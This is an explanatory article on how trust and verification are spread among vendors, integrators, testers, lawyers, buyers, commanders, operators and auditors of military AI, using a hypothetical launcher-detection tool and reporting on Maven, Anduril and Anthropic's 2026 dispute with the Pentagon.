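# Trust in the people behind military AI: vendors, testers, buyers, commanders, operators and auditors

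## Who are the people behind a military AI system?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that normally takes human perception or judgement, such as spotting a vehicle in drone footage, ranking possible targets or guiding a weapon onto one. The vendor, the company that sells the system, employs the developers who build it. An integrator connects it to the military's data and procedures, testers measure how well it performs, and lawyers and purchasing officials approve it. A commander then authorises its use in an operation, an operator runs it, and an auditor from outside the unit may later examine what happened. Most of these people never meet, and each acts on what others have told them, so the safety of military AI depends heavily on whether they are competent, honest and careful.

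Use of these systems grew quickly in 2026. The Maven Smart System, a US intelligence and targeting platform from the company Palantir, had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) attributes both figures to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, who linked the rise to the war with Iran. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). Maven is one project among many. Pentagon officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Neither count separates out the people or projects involved in choosing targets.

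### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that recommends or ranks options for a human to decide on. It combines intelligence from many sources for commanders. According to GAO, its image recognition picks out objects in photographs and video and directs analysts to unusual activity. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the Iran campaign, or about 340 a day. Stanley leads the department's adoption of AI, so he is not a neutral source, and the total doesn't show how much Maven contributed to any one strike. Still, the pace gives some idea of how little time people may have for each target.

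An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A probable example is a small winged Russian drone that crashed into a wall in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026, apparently while heading for a petrol station. The debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined this wreck and others, and they believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian news report, relays this from The New York Times. The account comes from one side in the war and describes the other side's weapon, and the investigators had to work backwards from wreckage to find out whether a person had picked the target.

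If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a civilian as a fighter, it attacks the civilian unless something stops it, but if a decision-support system makes the same error, a person still has to believe the output and act on it before anyone is harmed. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, call these direct and indirect risks. They also point out that autonomous weapons work only during a mission, whereas decision-support systems can help draw up target lists beforehand and assess the damage afterwards.

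The boundary between autonomous weapons and other systems is less firm than the definitions suggest. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the US Patriot air-defence missile system. In manual mode, an operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the target itself. The machine, its makers and its testers are the same in both modes, so whether a Patriot battery counts as an autonomous weapon depends on which mode it is in and on the orders about who may change it.

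### One tool, from first request to audit

Suppose an army uses a tool to find mobile rocket launchers in drone video. The tool draws a box around each suspected launcher and gives it a score between 0 and 1. An operator accepts or rejects each box, and accepted boxes go onto a target list. This makes the tool a decision-support system. An attack drone with the same recognition software built in would be an autonomous weapon.

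A military AI system starts with an official who writes down a need, such as finding launchers in a certain kind of terrain by day and night. The official has reports of launchers that got away, but must take an engineer's word for what is technically possible. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit 49 specialists helped write, calls for political and strategic decision-makers to settle where the system may work, how much risk is acceptable, and how a human can step in before anyone builds it. They can also decide that they don't want the system. In *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle*, Dorsey, Assaad and colleagues (2026) put the question of whether to have the system ahead of any question about responsible use.

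The vendor's developers then collect thousands of images, pay people to label the launchers in them, and train the model. They choose the data, the method and the layout of the operator's screen. They will understand the inside of the tool better than anyone later in the chain, but they may never have seen a launcher under camouflage netting in a real war, so they depend on the labellers and on what the military has told them about the battlefield.

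Next the integrator feeds live drone video into the model and sends its output to the army's map and target list. If the integrator compresses the video to save bandwidth, the model receives blurrier pictures than it learned from, and nobody may notice unless the developers have said how sharp the pictures need to be. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht argue in *Integrators at War* (2025) that people overlook the integrator's role and tend to blame failures on "design faults" or "user error". They write about AI advice on whether to go to war, not AI that picks out launchers, but the gap between a system's builders and its users is much the same. They illustrate this gap with Japanese naval codes in 1942. They note that the mathematics behind most cryptography is robust and that the weakness usually lies in how people use it. Japanese operators kept reusing the same codewords for places, which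 helped American codebreakers work out that Midway was the next target.

Testers run the tool on footage that the developers have supposedly never used, and perhaps in a field exercise. They decide what to measure and whether to report the tool as ready. They can count its hits and misses, but may have only the vendor's word that the developers never used the test footage.

Their report goes to the lawyers, who carry out a legal review, a state's assessment of whether it could lawfully use a new weapon, means or method of warfare. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties to do this. Müller and colleagues think the duty arguably extends to software that only advises, though this is debatable. The lawyers see test results and a description of the intended use, and they generally can't check either for themselves. Armies don't lack lawyers.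 Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, cite a 2019 count of more than 10,000 who advise the US Defense Department, on matters from weapons purchases to live operations. The problem is more often timing, because a review late in the process can leave a ministry to choose between an expensive redesign and a legally doubtful system.

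The buyer decides which product to pay for and on what terms, based on bids, demonstrations and the earlier reports. In practice, the army may well sign a contract before the system is built, or buy a finished product. Researchers at SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute where Blanchard and Bruun work, warn that buying off the shelf is quicker but gives the military less control over design, development and testing. The buyer then has to rely more on what the vendor says.

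A commander now decides whether to use the tool in an operation, and where, against what and for how long. The commander has a summary of the tests, some legal advice and intelligence about the enemy. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* sensibly argues that commanders don't need to code, just as nobody expects them to know the physics of bullets. But they do need to understand the risks thoroughly, and for a system like this one they have to get that understanding from other people.

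The operator sees a box on a screen with a score, say 0.93, and has perhaps twenty seconds to respond. Other people did almost all the work that produced that score. Afterwards, an auditor may check the logs to see what the tool displayed and what the operator did, if the unit kept logs and hands over all of them. Other auditors examine whole programmes. GAO, for instance, recommended in October 2026 that the Pentagon's chief AI office define the roles and responsibilities in the forum where officials are meant to settle questions about responsible AI.

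Real systems vary, but the same dependencies turn up often enough to set out in a table.

| Person | Decision made | Evidence available | Person depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official who states the need | Purpose, places of use, acceptable risk | Field reports, military doctrine | Engineers, for what is possible |
| Developer | Training data, model, screen design | Data, code, in-house results | Labellers, for accuracy; the military, for a true picture of the battlefield |
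| Integrator | Which data go in and where outputs go | The model running on military software | Developers, for the model's limits; operators, for how they really work |
| Tester | What to measure; whether to report the tool as ready | Results from test footage and exercises | Vendor, for what the model has already seen |
| Legal reviewer | Whether lawful use is possible, and within what limits | Test reports, description of intended use | Testers, for error rates; planners, for the intended use |
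| Buyer | Which product, on what terms | Bids, demonstrations, test and legal reports | Vendor, for whatever the contract leaves closed to inspection |
| Commander | Whether, where, when and against what to use it | Summary of known limits, legal advice, intelligence | Testers and lawyers; trainers, for the operators' skill |
| Operator | Accept, reject or stop | The image, the score and any context on screen | Everyone above |
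| Auditor | What happened and what should change | Logs, documents, interviews | The unit and the vendor, for complete records |

### Why early decisions limit later control

Just Security argues that human control over military AI is better understood as a chain of judgements by developers, commanders and operators, and that operators in some ways have the least control. Public debate nonetheless tends to focus on the operator. An analysis from the Hoover Institution also observes that an autonomous system is most autonomous at the moment of use, and that humans have more control earlier in its development. *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement*, from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point, lists software architecture, training data, testing methods and the means of human oversight among the things that developers establish early and that are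 difficult and expensive to change later.

Suppose the developers of the launcher tool trained it on a lot of footage from dry, open country in summer and almost none from snowy farmland. In a winter war, it might give a long timber lorry a score of 0.93, the same as a real launcher, because the score measures resemblance to the training images. The operator can't tell from the screen which images were missing. The commander could keep the tool out of snowy areas, but only if they knew about the gap in the data. This is why the AutoPractices Project asks developers to record the limits of their data, including the region it comes from, and to make sure people read and understand the record.

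The error threshold, here the score above which the tool displays a box, works differently. In an invented example, the drones film 10,000 vehicles a day, of which 20 are launchers. With a strict threshold, the tool finds 16 of the launchers and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 9,980 vehicles, or about 10, so the operator gets about 26 boxes. With a looser threshold, it finds 19 launchers and wrongly flags 1% of the other vehicles, or about 100. The operator then gets about 119 boxes, and about five out of six are wrong. If a proper check takes two minutes, the day's checking grows from under an hour to about four hours.

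Choosing a setting means weighing three more launchers found against ninety more harmless vehicles put forward as targets, and neither setting is the correct one. Someone has usually made that choice before the operator logs on. Under the strict setting, the operator never sees the four missed launchers, so even a careful operator cannot catch them. The developers could return some control by letting the commander adjust the threshold in the field, but the commander could choose only among the trade-offs possible with this model. Better trade-offs would require new data and new training. In an autonomous weapon, harmless vehicles wrongly marked as targets would be attacked unless some other safeguard intervened.

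Commanders and operators still have some control over how a system is used. Just Security notes that a commander who confines a system to one area, one class of target and a few hours may do more good than an operator's last-minute override. Only operators, though, are in a position to watch the system at work and stop it. Decisions made earlier in the chain shape these later ones but can't replace them. A developer can decide what launchers look like in general, but only people close to the event can tell whether a particular vehicle is, at that moment, a launcher with a family sheltering behind it.

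Spreading control across a system's whole life risks leaving nobody answerable for the result, because everyone has a share in it. Assaad and Hepworth (2025) try to address this in their definition of responsible AI, which requires that people can trace and account for actions across the system's life, and treats those actions as human throughout. Dorsey and colleagues worry that talk of a "lifecycle" could shrink to a checklist that looks like oversight but constrains nobody. Their main remedy is to keep written records, from the planning stage onwards, of intended uses, assumptions, test methods, known limits and human reviews. For the launcher tool, those records would include who chose the threshold and why, and a warning about the missing winter footage that reaches the commander before it snows.

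## What does it mean to trust these people, and why not just trust the machine?

A warning about missing winter footage helps a commander only if the developers wrote it honestly and someone passed it on. The commander wasn't there and can't repeat their work, so has to trust them. Trust here means being willing to depend on a person or office for a particular task, at some risk, because of what one believes about their competence and motives. In the usual analysis, which the philosopher Nathan Wood sets out in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026), trust involves someone who trusts, someone they trust, and something they expect that person to do. People often leave out the last part. It matters because a commander might reasonably trust a tester to count hits and misses correctly, but not to tell a general that a favourite project has failed.

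Reliance requires less than trust. It means depending on something because one expects it to perform, with no belief about its motives. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, borrow an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, in which a man called John brings extra sandwiches to work every day. His colleagues can rely on the sandwiches and be disappointed when there are none, but they have no right to feel betrayed, because John had no obligation to bring them. A tester does owe the commander an honest report, so hiding a failure wrongs the commander as well as disappointing them.

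Motives matter too. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, discusses a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal action. They can rely on him while the fear lasts, but Ryan denies that they can trust him. A vendor that admits defects only because the contract punishes concealment is in much the same position. A buyer may be content with that, but should then check that the penalty is still enough to keep the vendor honest.

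### A tester who is skilled but not candid

A person can be trustworthy in some ways and not in others. The psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman began with 62 words and phrases related to trust, such as "skilled" and "honest". They asked people whether each was closer to trusting that someone can complete a task or to trusting that they won't put you at risk. In *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (2023), Malle and Ullman recall that they expected two clusters and found four: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. They group reliable and capable as performance trust, and sincere and ethical as moral trust. When people sorted 32 of the words into bins with those four labels, between 51% and 88% agreed on where the top words in each bin belonged.

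The HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) lists all sixteen words in the finished questionnaire. It puts "skilled" under "capable" and "candid" under "sincere", so a person can score high on one and low on the other.

Such a person might test the launcher tool on footage of 1,000 launchers, 900 in dry country and 100 in snow. The tool finds 855 of the launchers in dry country (95%) and 40 of those in snow (40%). The tester works out both rates correctly but reports only that the tool finds about 90% of launchers, which is true because it found 895 of the 1,000. A commander who then uses the tool in a winter war will miss more than half of the launchers there, and the report contains no warning of this.

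More skill wouldn't help, because a better tester could measure the 40% more precisely and still leave it out. A candid tester with less skill might never have thought of testing in snow. That is also bad, but they would at least admit they hadn't done it when the commander asked. Skill and candour also need different evidence. Past test results that later matched performance in the field are a sign of skill. To judge candour, a commander would need to know how the tester has handled unwelcome results, for instance whether they have ever reported a failure that lost somebody a contract.

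The number four isn't settled. A later study, in which 92 people sorted 41 terms into groups of their own making, found five dimensions, adding benevolence. Ullman and Malle's *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (2019), with 798 participants, found that two dimensions fit best, reliable-capable and ethical-sincere. Ratings on the separate scales also tend to rise and fall together, and Malle and Ullman suggest that people may distinguish these qualities more finely in the abstract than when they judge a particular person or robot. If so, a commander who is impressed by a tester's skill may also assume that the tester is candid, though this is a guess, since nobody in these studies was an officer reading a test report. Every version still separates performance from morality, which is the only distinction the tester example needs.

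### The argument that machines can't earn trust

If trust includes a belief about motives, it is hard to see how a machine could earn it. Ryan argues roughly as follows.

1. To trust someone to do something, a person must be confident that they will do it, believe them competent to do it, and be vulnerable if they don't.
2. Trust also requires that a failure could be a betrayal, and that the trusted party acts from goodwill or from a commitment for which others can hold them responsible.
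3. A machine can meet the conditions in the first premise.
4. It can't meet those in the second. It feels no goodwill and is not a fit subject of blame, so when it fails, it disappoints people without betraying them.
5. People can therefore rely on machines, but they can't trust them.

Ryan adds that people can still trust the individuals and organisations that develop, deploy and use AI. Users of eBay rely on its algorithms and trust the company, and if the algorithms harm them, the people behind the site have broken that trust. Calling the software "trustworthy" can help those people avoid responsibility.

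The second premise is the weak point. Some philosophers hold that trust is just a rational prediction of what someone will do, and on that view machines can be trusted. Ryan responds with the example of the sexist employer. If prediction were enough, the employer's staff would trust him, and Ryan thinks they obviously don't. Ryan also limits the argument to narrow AI, built for specific tasks, so the claim about goodwill might need rethinking for more general systems.

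Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *AI & Global Governance*, Bryson (2018) describes trust as a relationship between peers, and people and software are not peers. Bryson adds that nobody should need to trust AI, because engineers can build it so that people can find out what it did and hold the humans behind it to account. The machine can't take the blame itself, Bryson argues, because legal deterrence works by making people suffer the loss of status, liberty or property, and no AI system can be built that penalties would deter in the same way. Bryson says a company that could make its AI a legal person would have "the ultimate shell company".

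Kelp and Simion think that arguments like Ryan's get trust wrong. On their account, being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations, and machines have something like obligations because they have functions. A car's navigation system, for example, ought to plot an accurate route. People also often say that they trust their own new car and distrust the neighbour's old one, and Ryan's view implies that they are mistaken.

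That is a fair point about ordinary English, but Kelp and Simion's account has a consequence that matters more for weapons than the choice of word. They accept that a video recommender designed to keep people watching is fully trustworthy at that task even if it spreads conspiracy theories, because preventing those isn't one of its functions. By the same reasoning, the launcher tool could be trustworthy at marking launchers and have no obligation towards a family sheltering behind one. Somebody decided what the tool was for, and its accuracy doesn't show whether they decided well. Keeping the word "trust" for people at least makes it harder for a vendor to answer a question about its own honesty with a chart of the model's accuracy.

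### Thick trust, thin trust and dog handlers

Soldiers may need more from a weapon than a record of working well. Roff and Danks, in *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, distinguish thin trust, which is knowing what something will do, from thick trust, which is knowing why. Thin trust is enough for a rifle or a truck in familiar conditions. Soldiers need thick trust in one another because battles create situations their training didn't cover, and knowing what a comrade cares about lets them make a good guess at what that comrade will do.

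Roff and Danks have in mind autonomous weapons that can respond to a changing context and plan beyond the immediate goal. They thought such weapons probably didn't exist yet. These weapons would behave in too many ways for thin trust, and soldiers wouldn't know their reasons, if they can be said to have reasons. So, paradoxically, more autonomy leads to less trust. In an interview with Increment, *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks gives the example of someone who tells a robot to clear a room of hostile forces. That person doesn't know how the robot will move through the room or whom it will count as hostile. To predict that, they would need to know what the system prioritises.

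Taken with Ryan's argument, this seems to mean that soldiers need a kind of trust that machines can't support. I think the conflict is partly about the word "trust". Knowing what a weapon prioritises is part of knowing how it works, and doesn't require believing that the weapon means well. Ryan could call trust based on this knowledge well-informed reliance. But soldiers would still need to get the knowledge, and Roff and Danks suggest three ways, all of which depend on people. A specialised soldier could act as the weapon's handler, the whole unit could train with it in boot camp or on low-stakes missions, or the military could change how it develops and buys weapons so that everyone involved understands them.

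Wood builds on the handler idea by comparing AI whose inner workings people can't follow to a combat assault dog. Nobody can inspect a dog's reasoning, but a handler who has trained with it learns when it is likely to misbehave. Two Labradors told to fetch will both obey, but a hunting dog will run straight for the object, while a guide dog will look after its owner first. On this view, trust comes more from familiarity than from transparency. Wood therefore wants future handlers to be present while developers train the system, trying to trick it and break it, and again when engineers repair or retrain it. An army can't buy a trained dog and expect it to obey a stranger, and Wood thinks the same is true of AI. This is a problem for ministries that prefer to buy finished products.

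Wood also applies Malle and Ullman's four dimensions of trust to an opaque targeting system. If the system repeatedly passes tests in varied conditions, people can call it capable and reliable. If it always holds back when a target is unclear, they might even call it ethical, in a loose sense. Wood doubts that an AI could be sincere. Whether to trust the system also depends on the job. A highly lethal drone might suit a regular unit fighting another army but be useless or even harmful to peacekeepers.

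Wood's *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024) argues that having a system explain its outputs helps designers and troubleshooters far more than soldiers in a fight. In one example, two heatmaps marked the parts of a dog photograph that an image classifier had used as evidence, one for a Siberian husky and the other for a transverse flute. The maps looked almost the same, but an operator who saw only the husky map might have found it convincing. Wood also worries that explanations will persuade armies that anyone trained on one system can safely run another.

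The comparison with dogs has limits, several of which Wood admits. A fault in one model can spread across many networked drones, while a panicking dog is a single animal. Soldiers also get attached to machines that are supposed to be expendable. One bomb-disposal soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot. And even pet owners who know their animals well don't always predict their behavior accurately without some technical knowledge. A handler's feel for a system may be wrong in the same way, or out of date after a software update, and it could become automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking. A unit could guard against this by asking handlers to write down what they expect the system to do and comparing that with what it does.

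Wood holds the handler responsible for the outcome, as a dog handler is responsible for a bite. This rule is clear, but it is fair only if the handler had the access that Wood describes. An operator who first sees the launcher tool on the day of the operation has not had that access.

### Five points of trust, and two calculations

A handler can get to know one system well, but not everyone whose work went into it. Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, identify five points at which a military needs an appropriate level of trust. They knowingly use "trust" more loosely than Ryan would, to cover expectations of the machine as well as of people. Applied to the launcher tool, the points are:

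- deployment trust, in the decision to use AI for finding launchers at all;
- data trust, in the training footage and the live video;
- process trust, in how the model turns video into scores, and in the people who work alongside it;
- output trust, in the boxes on the screen;
- organisational trust, in the headquarters around the tool, including whether anyone there can catch its mistakes.

A story from the French army illustrates process trust. When the army brought in machines to pack parachutes, the parachute regiments lost confidence in the packing. The army then made the machine's supervisor jump with one of its parachutes, chosen at random, which helped restore their confidence. One jump is almost worthless as a test of the machine, because if one parachute in a hundred were faulty, the supervisor would still have a 99% chance of picking a good one. But a supervisor who has to jump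 has a strong motive to look after the machine, and jumping shows real belief in it. Balis and O'Neill call this transitive trust, meaning that confidence in a person carries over to the technology. They expect it to weaken as AI spreads and fewer users know the people who made it.

They also describe the five points as multiplicative, so if trust in one is zero, trust in the whole is zero. They give no numbers, but the idea is sensible. If an enemy has fed the tool false video, the boxes the tool draws aren't worth acting on, however well run the headquarters is. If trust in each point is treated as an ordinary probability, trust in the whole can also be low when none of the five is near zero.

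Suppose four judgements all have to be right: the developers labelled the images correctly, the integrator kept the video sharp enough, the testers measured the right thing, and the operator read the screen properly. Each is 95% likely to be right, and the errors are unrelated. The chance that all four are right is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81,

or about 81%. Everyone involved looks dependable, and there is still nearly one chance in five that something is wrong. To get the whole chain back up to 95%, each judgement would have to be about 98.7% likely to be right.

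Several checks can work well together even if each one is unreliable, because a defect gets through only if every check misses it. Suppose a system has 160 defects and goes through four independent checks, each of which catches half the defects that reach it. The number left falls to 80, then 40, then 20, then 10, which is one in sixteen of the original defects.

Now suppose that the tester, the lawyer, the buyer and the commander's staff all work from the same vendor report, and that it leaves out half of the defects. All four catch the same half, so 80 defects get through instead of 10, as many as if only one of them had checked. If one of the four works independently and catches half of what the report left out, the number falls to 40. Adding a fifth reader of the same report would not reduce it. A military that wants to know how safe its system is should therefore ask where each checker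 got their information before it counts the checks.

### Trust as a political word

Some critics object to the talk of trust. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024), a study of American, British and Australian defence documents, argues that such language helps militaries to adopt AI and draws attention away from whom they will use it against, and why. Britain's defence AI strategy, for example, calls trust "a fundamental, cross-cutting enabler of any large-scale use of AI". The Royal Australian Navy announces that it will develop "trusted autonomous capabilities", as though the trust were already assured. In these documents, the three countries also tend to assume that their own side will be trustworthy and the enemy won't.

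By its own account, the study doesn't show whether this language has changed what militaries do. But it describes the language persuasively, and the RUSI paper fits that description fairly well. Balis and O'Neill assume that trust is essential to adopting military AI effectively, largely set aside ethical and legal questions, and build on an earlier report by QinetiQ, a defence company. Their five points may still be right, and they warn against trusting too much, but they spend more time on how to build trust than on when to refuse it.

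McFarland observes in *Reconciling Trust and Control* that legal discussions are usually about whether humans can exert appropriate control over AI, whereas people who speak of trust accept some uncertainty about what the system will do. But a commander who controls a weapon through settings that other people designed and tested still has to trust those people.

The word "trust" loses some of its appeal when we specify who trusts whom to do what. "Trusted AI" specifies neither who is doing the trusting nor the task, so it can mean almost anything, while "the commander trusts this tester to report failures in snow" could turn out to be false. Being specific doesn't answer the whole objection, however. An honest vendor, a candid tester and a careful operator could all do their jobs well in an unlawful campaign. Trust in a military's staff can't settle whether it should be attacking the people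 it targets at all.

### Who verifies?

Another objection is that institutions should rely on checks instead of trust. Bryson wants developers to log what code they write, when, why and by whom, to document their tests, to monitor the software in use, and to be liable unless they can prove this due diligence. Bryson's model is driverless cars, and a 2018 post says that after every fatal crash the world knew within a week what the car had perceived and why it had acted as it did. In *Posts in 2018*, a web page that summarises the year's writing, Bryson (2018) even says that with accountability "trust isn't needed". *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* is more modest. It asks developers to make claims precise enough for others to test against evidence, because otherwise the people who use or are affected by AI are vulnerable to vague or false ones.

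Verification helps, but people still have to do it. A log that records every box and every click is far better than an operator's memory, and a vendor that knows others will check its claims has a reason to make them accurate. But someone has to decide what the log records, store it, and interpret it. If the tester who left out the snow results also runs the verification, the extra paperwork gives the army no more reason to trust the results. An outside auditor would be better, but the army would then have to trust the auditor and the unit that hands over the files.

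This doesn't go on for ever, and verification is still useful. Checking can replace a large, vague act of trust ("the vendor says it works") with a smaller one ("the auditor copied these files correctly"), and two auditors with different employers can check each other. Bryson writes on the same page that the more you know, the less you need to trust, which seems right, though knowing more still leaves you far from needing no trust at all.

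In war, people have to take more on trust. An operator with twenty seconds to act can verify very little. Secrecy keeps most outsiders from seeing the evidence, and a weapon may leave only wreckage, as the drone in Zaporizhzhia did. The kind of accountability Bryson describes also comes mostly after the damage, but the commander has to decide beforehand.

All of this gets harder if people are dishonest. In a 2024 paper, Wood openly assumes that the people who develop and deploy military AI are at least trying to act in good faith, which includes trying to carry out the legal review that Article 36 requires. Wood infers from this that they will generally choose conservative settings, such as the launcher tool's strict threshold.

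Many people will deserve to be trusted to act in good faith, but a procedure shouldn't depend on it. A ministry that is losing a war has a reason to prefer a looser threshold, and a reviewer who wants to avoid trouble can approve it without reading the error rates. A handler who knows the system well will notice it marking timber lorries as targets, but can't do much if nobody will listen. Bad faith also invalidates calculations that treat the checks as independent, because one official who picks the testers, edits their report and briefs the lawyers can make every check miss the same defects.

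So the most useful evidence is the kind that would still be informative if someone were lying. In the skilled tester's case, the army could give the raw footage and the tool to a second team that answers to a different boss, and ask that team for separate results in dry country and in snow.

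## How far can a vendor's word be taken?

A second team can test the launcher tool only if it has the tool, suitable footage and some idea of where the tool might fail. The vendor has the best idea of this because it knows which images the developers trained the model on, and so which kinds of terrain, weather and camouflage are missing. The developers probably also keep pictures that the model gets wrong, because they need them to improve it. A tester who found timber lorries in snow among those pictures would know what to try first.

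The vendor also knows how it got the results in its brochure. Suppose it sells an attack drone that hits its target half the time, and it films ten demonstrations of four shots each. The chance that all four shots hit in any one demonstration is 1/16, or about 6%. The chance that at least one of the ten goes perfectly is

1 − (15/16)¹⁰ ≈ 0.48.

So the vendor has almost an even chance of having a genuine film of a mediocre drone hitting four targets out of four. A buyer who sees only that film cannot know about the other nine.

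What a buyer learns about a product can go out of date when the vendor updates it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how this happens with Claude, a large language model (software trained on huge amounts of text to produce language and carry out tasks) that the company Anthropic has supplied to the Pentagon. Anthropic can't patch Claude the way other companies patch ordinary software. It trains a new model to replace the old one, and cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before approving it. The earlier test results then describe a model that is no longer in use. The vendor's knowledge is also limited, because Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon types into Claude and so doesn't know what the military is using it for.

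### Developers and vendors

Developers may deserve more or less trust than the company that employs them. They know the model's faults, but they seldom decide what to tell the buyer. The vendor decides that, and it gets paid when a ministry signs the contract. If it keeps quiet about a flaw, the harm comes later and falls mostly on other people. A warning can disappear without anyone lying. For example, an engineer might write "untested in snow", a manager might change this to "tested in dry terrain", and the sales team might then print "field-tested".

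Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, warn that hype can hide what AI products really do, and that some militaries lack the skilled staff to recognize this. They want buyers to keep the ability to test suppliers' claims independently. They also list commercial sensitivities among the obstacles that need more work.

A vendor can have honest reasons for secrecy. A rival could copy the training data, and an enemy could use a list of the model's failures to learn how to hide launchers. But these are reasons to limit who reads the list, and a defence ministry already employs people who can keep secrets. The vendor could let a few of them read it at its own offices. If the vendor refuses even that, the ministry should treat the missing list as a reason for doubt, even if the advertised results are good.

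The company that signs the contract may know little about the model. Goussac and Boulanin note that a single weapon can contain several AI components, and the Pentagon got Claude through other companies' platforms. In such cases the buyer needs to ask which company trained the model, and whether that company has told the seller about the model's faults.

### Integrators and stale data

Even a vendor that tells the whole truth about its model can't vouch for what happens after an integrator connects it to other software. Müller and colleagues describe integrators as stuck in a "sandwich position" between developers, who often have no military experience, and users, who often have no technical training. They want integrators involved before anyone builds the model, so that developers learn how people will use it and users learn what its outputs mean. Integration can be difficult even when each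 part works. Aeroplanes and warships both worked in 1910, but no pilot landed on a moving ship until 1917, and the first to do so died five days later trying to do it again. Carriers became practical only after engineers added arrestor gear to stop the planes.

The launcher tool could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose it has correctly marked 16 launchers, and the integrator has linked it to a target list that updates every 45 minutes. Launchers move often. If half of those still in place leave every 15 minutes, 8 will have gone after 15 minutes, 12 after 30, and 14 by the time the list updates. Only two of the boxes will then still mark a launcher, and a family may have parked a van at one of the other 14 places. The operator will still see a score of 0.93 beside every box, because the score depends on the picture and not on its age.

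Here the developers' test results are accurate, the vendor repeated them honestly, and the operator read the screen correctly. The integrator could have prevented the error by showing the age of each picture and deleting boxes after, say, ten minutes. Choosing that limit requires soldiers' knowledge of how fast launchers move and engineers' knowledge of how long video takes to pass through the system. This is a good reason to think Müller and colleagues are right that the role is important.

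Müller and colleagues argue from concepts and historical examples, though, and don't measure how many failures begin with integration. They also admit that integrators may have little power. A senior officer can overrule them, or dismiss them if they are outside consultants, and people in that position tend to keep quiet about problems. Müller and colleagues therefore recommend mandatory training, minimum standards and contracts that reflect how much safety depends on integrators' work. Without such protection, giving integrators more responsibility could just let everyone else blame them for failures.

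### What happened when militaries looked

In September 2025 a US Army technology official wrote a memo about the security of a prototype for Next Generation Command and Control, a system meant to connect soldiers, sensors and commanders. The defence company Anduril led the team that built the prototype, and Palantir was one of its partners. In the memo, which Breaking Defense and other outlets reported on in October, the official called the prototype "very high risk" and wrote that the Army could not control who saw what, see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. One outside application had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment.

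Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot. Palantir replied that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. The Army's chief information officer said that the memo had helped the service deal with the problems. All of this may be true. The memo concerned an early prototype, and it doesn't show that any company lied. But Palantir's reply covers only its own platform, so it doesn't rule out an enemy getting into the system through another company's application.

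In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen uncrewed boats using Anduril's software had failed during a Navy exercise off California. It also reported that Ukrainian troops had stopped using the company's Altius attack drones in 2024 after some crashed or missed their targets. Anduril answered that such setbacks are normal in weapons development and don't point to a basic flaw in its technology. That is a reasonable reply about tests, since a company whose tests never fail is probably not testing hard enough. Leaked failures are also as selective as promotional films, and nobody can work out a failure rate without knowing how many trials went well. But the Ukrainian troops were using the drones at the front, and the most important question in their case is how much Anduril had told them beforehand.

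### Anthropic, the Pentagon and "any lawful use"

In 2026 Anthropic told the Pentagon what it thought Claude could not safely do, and the Pentagon decided as a result that it could no longer trust the company.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026, as part of a wider AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause, which prevents vendors from forbidding anything the law allows, into every contract for AI services.

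Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where mistakes could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to handle, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The company repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

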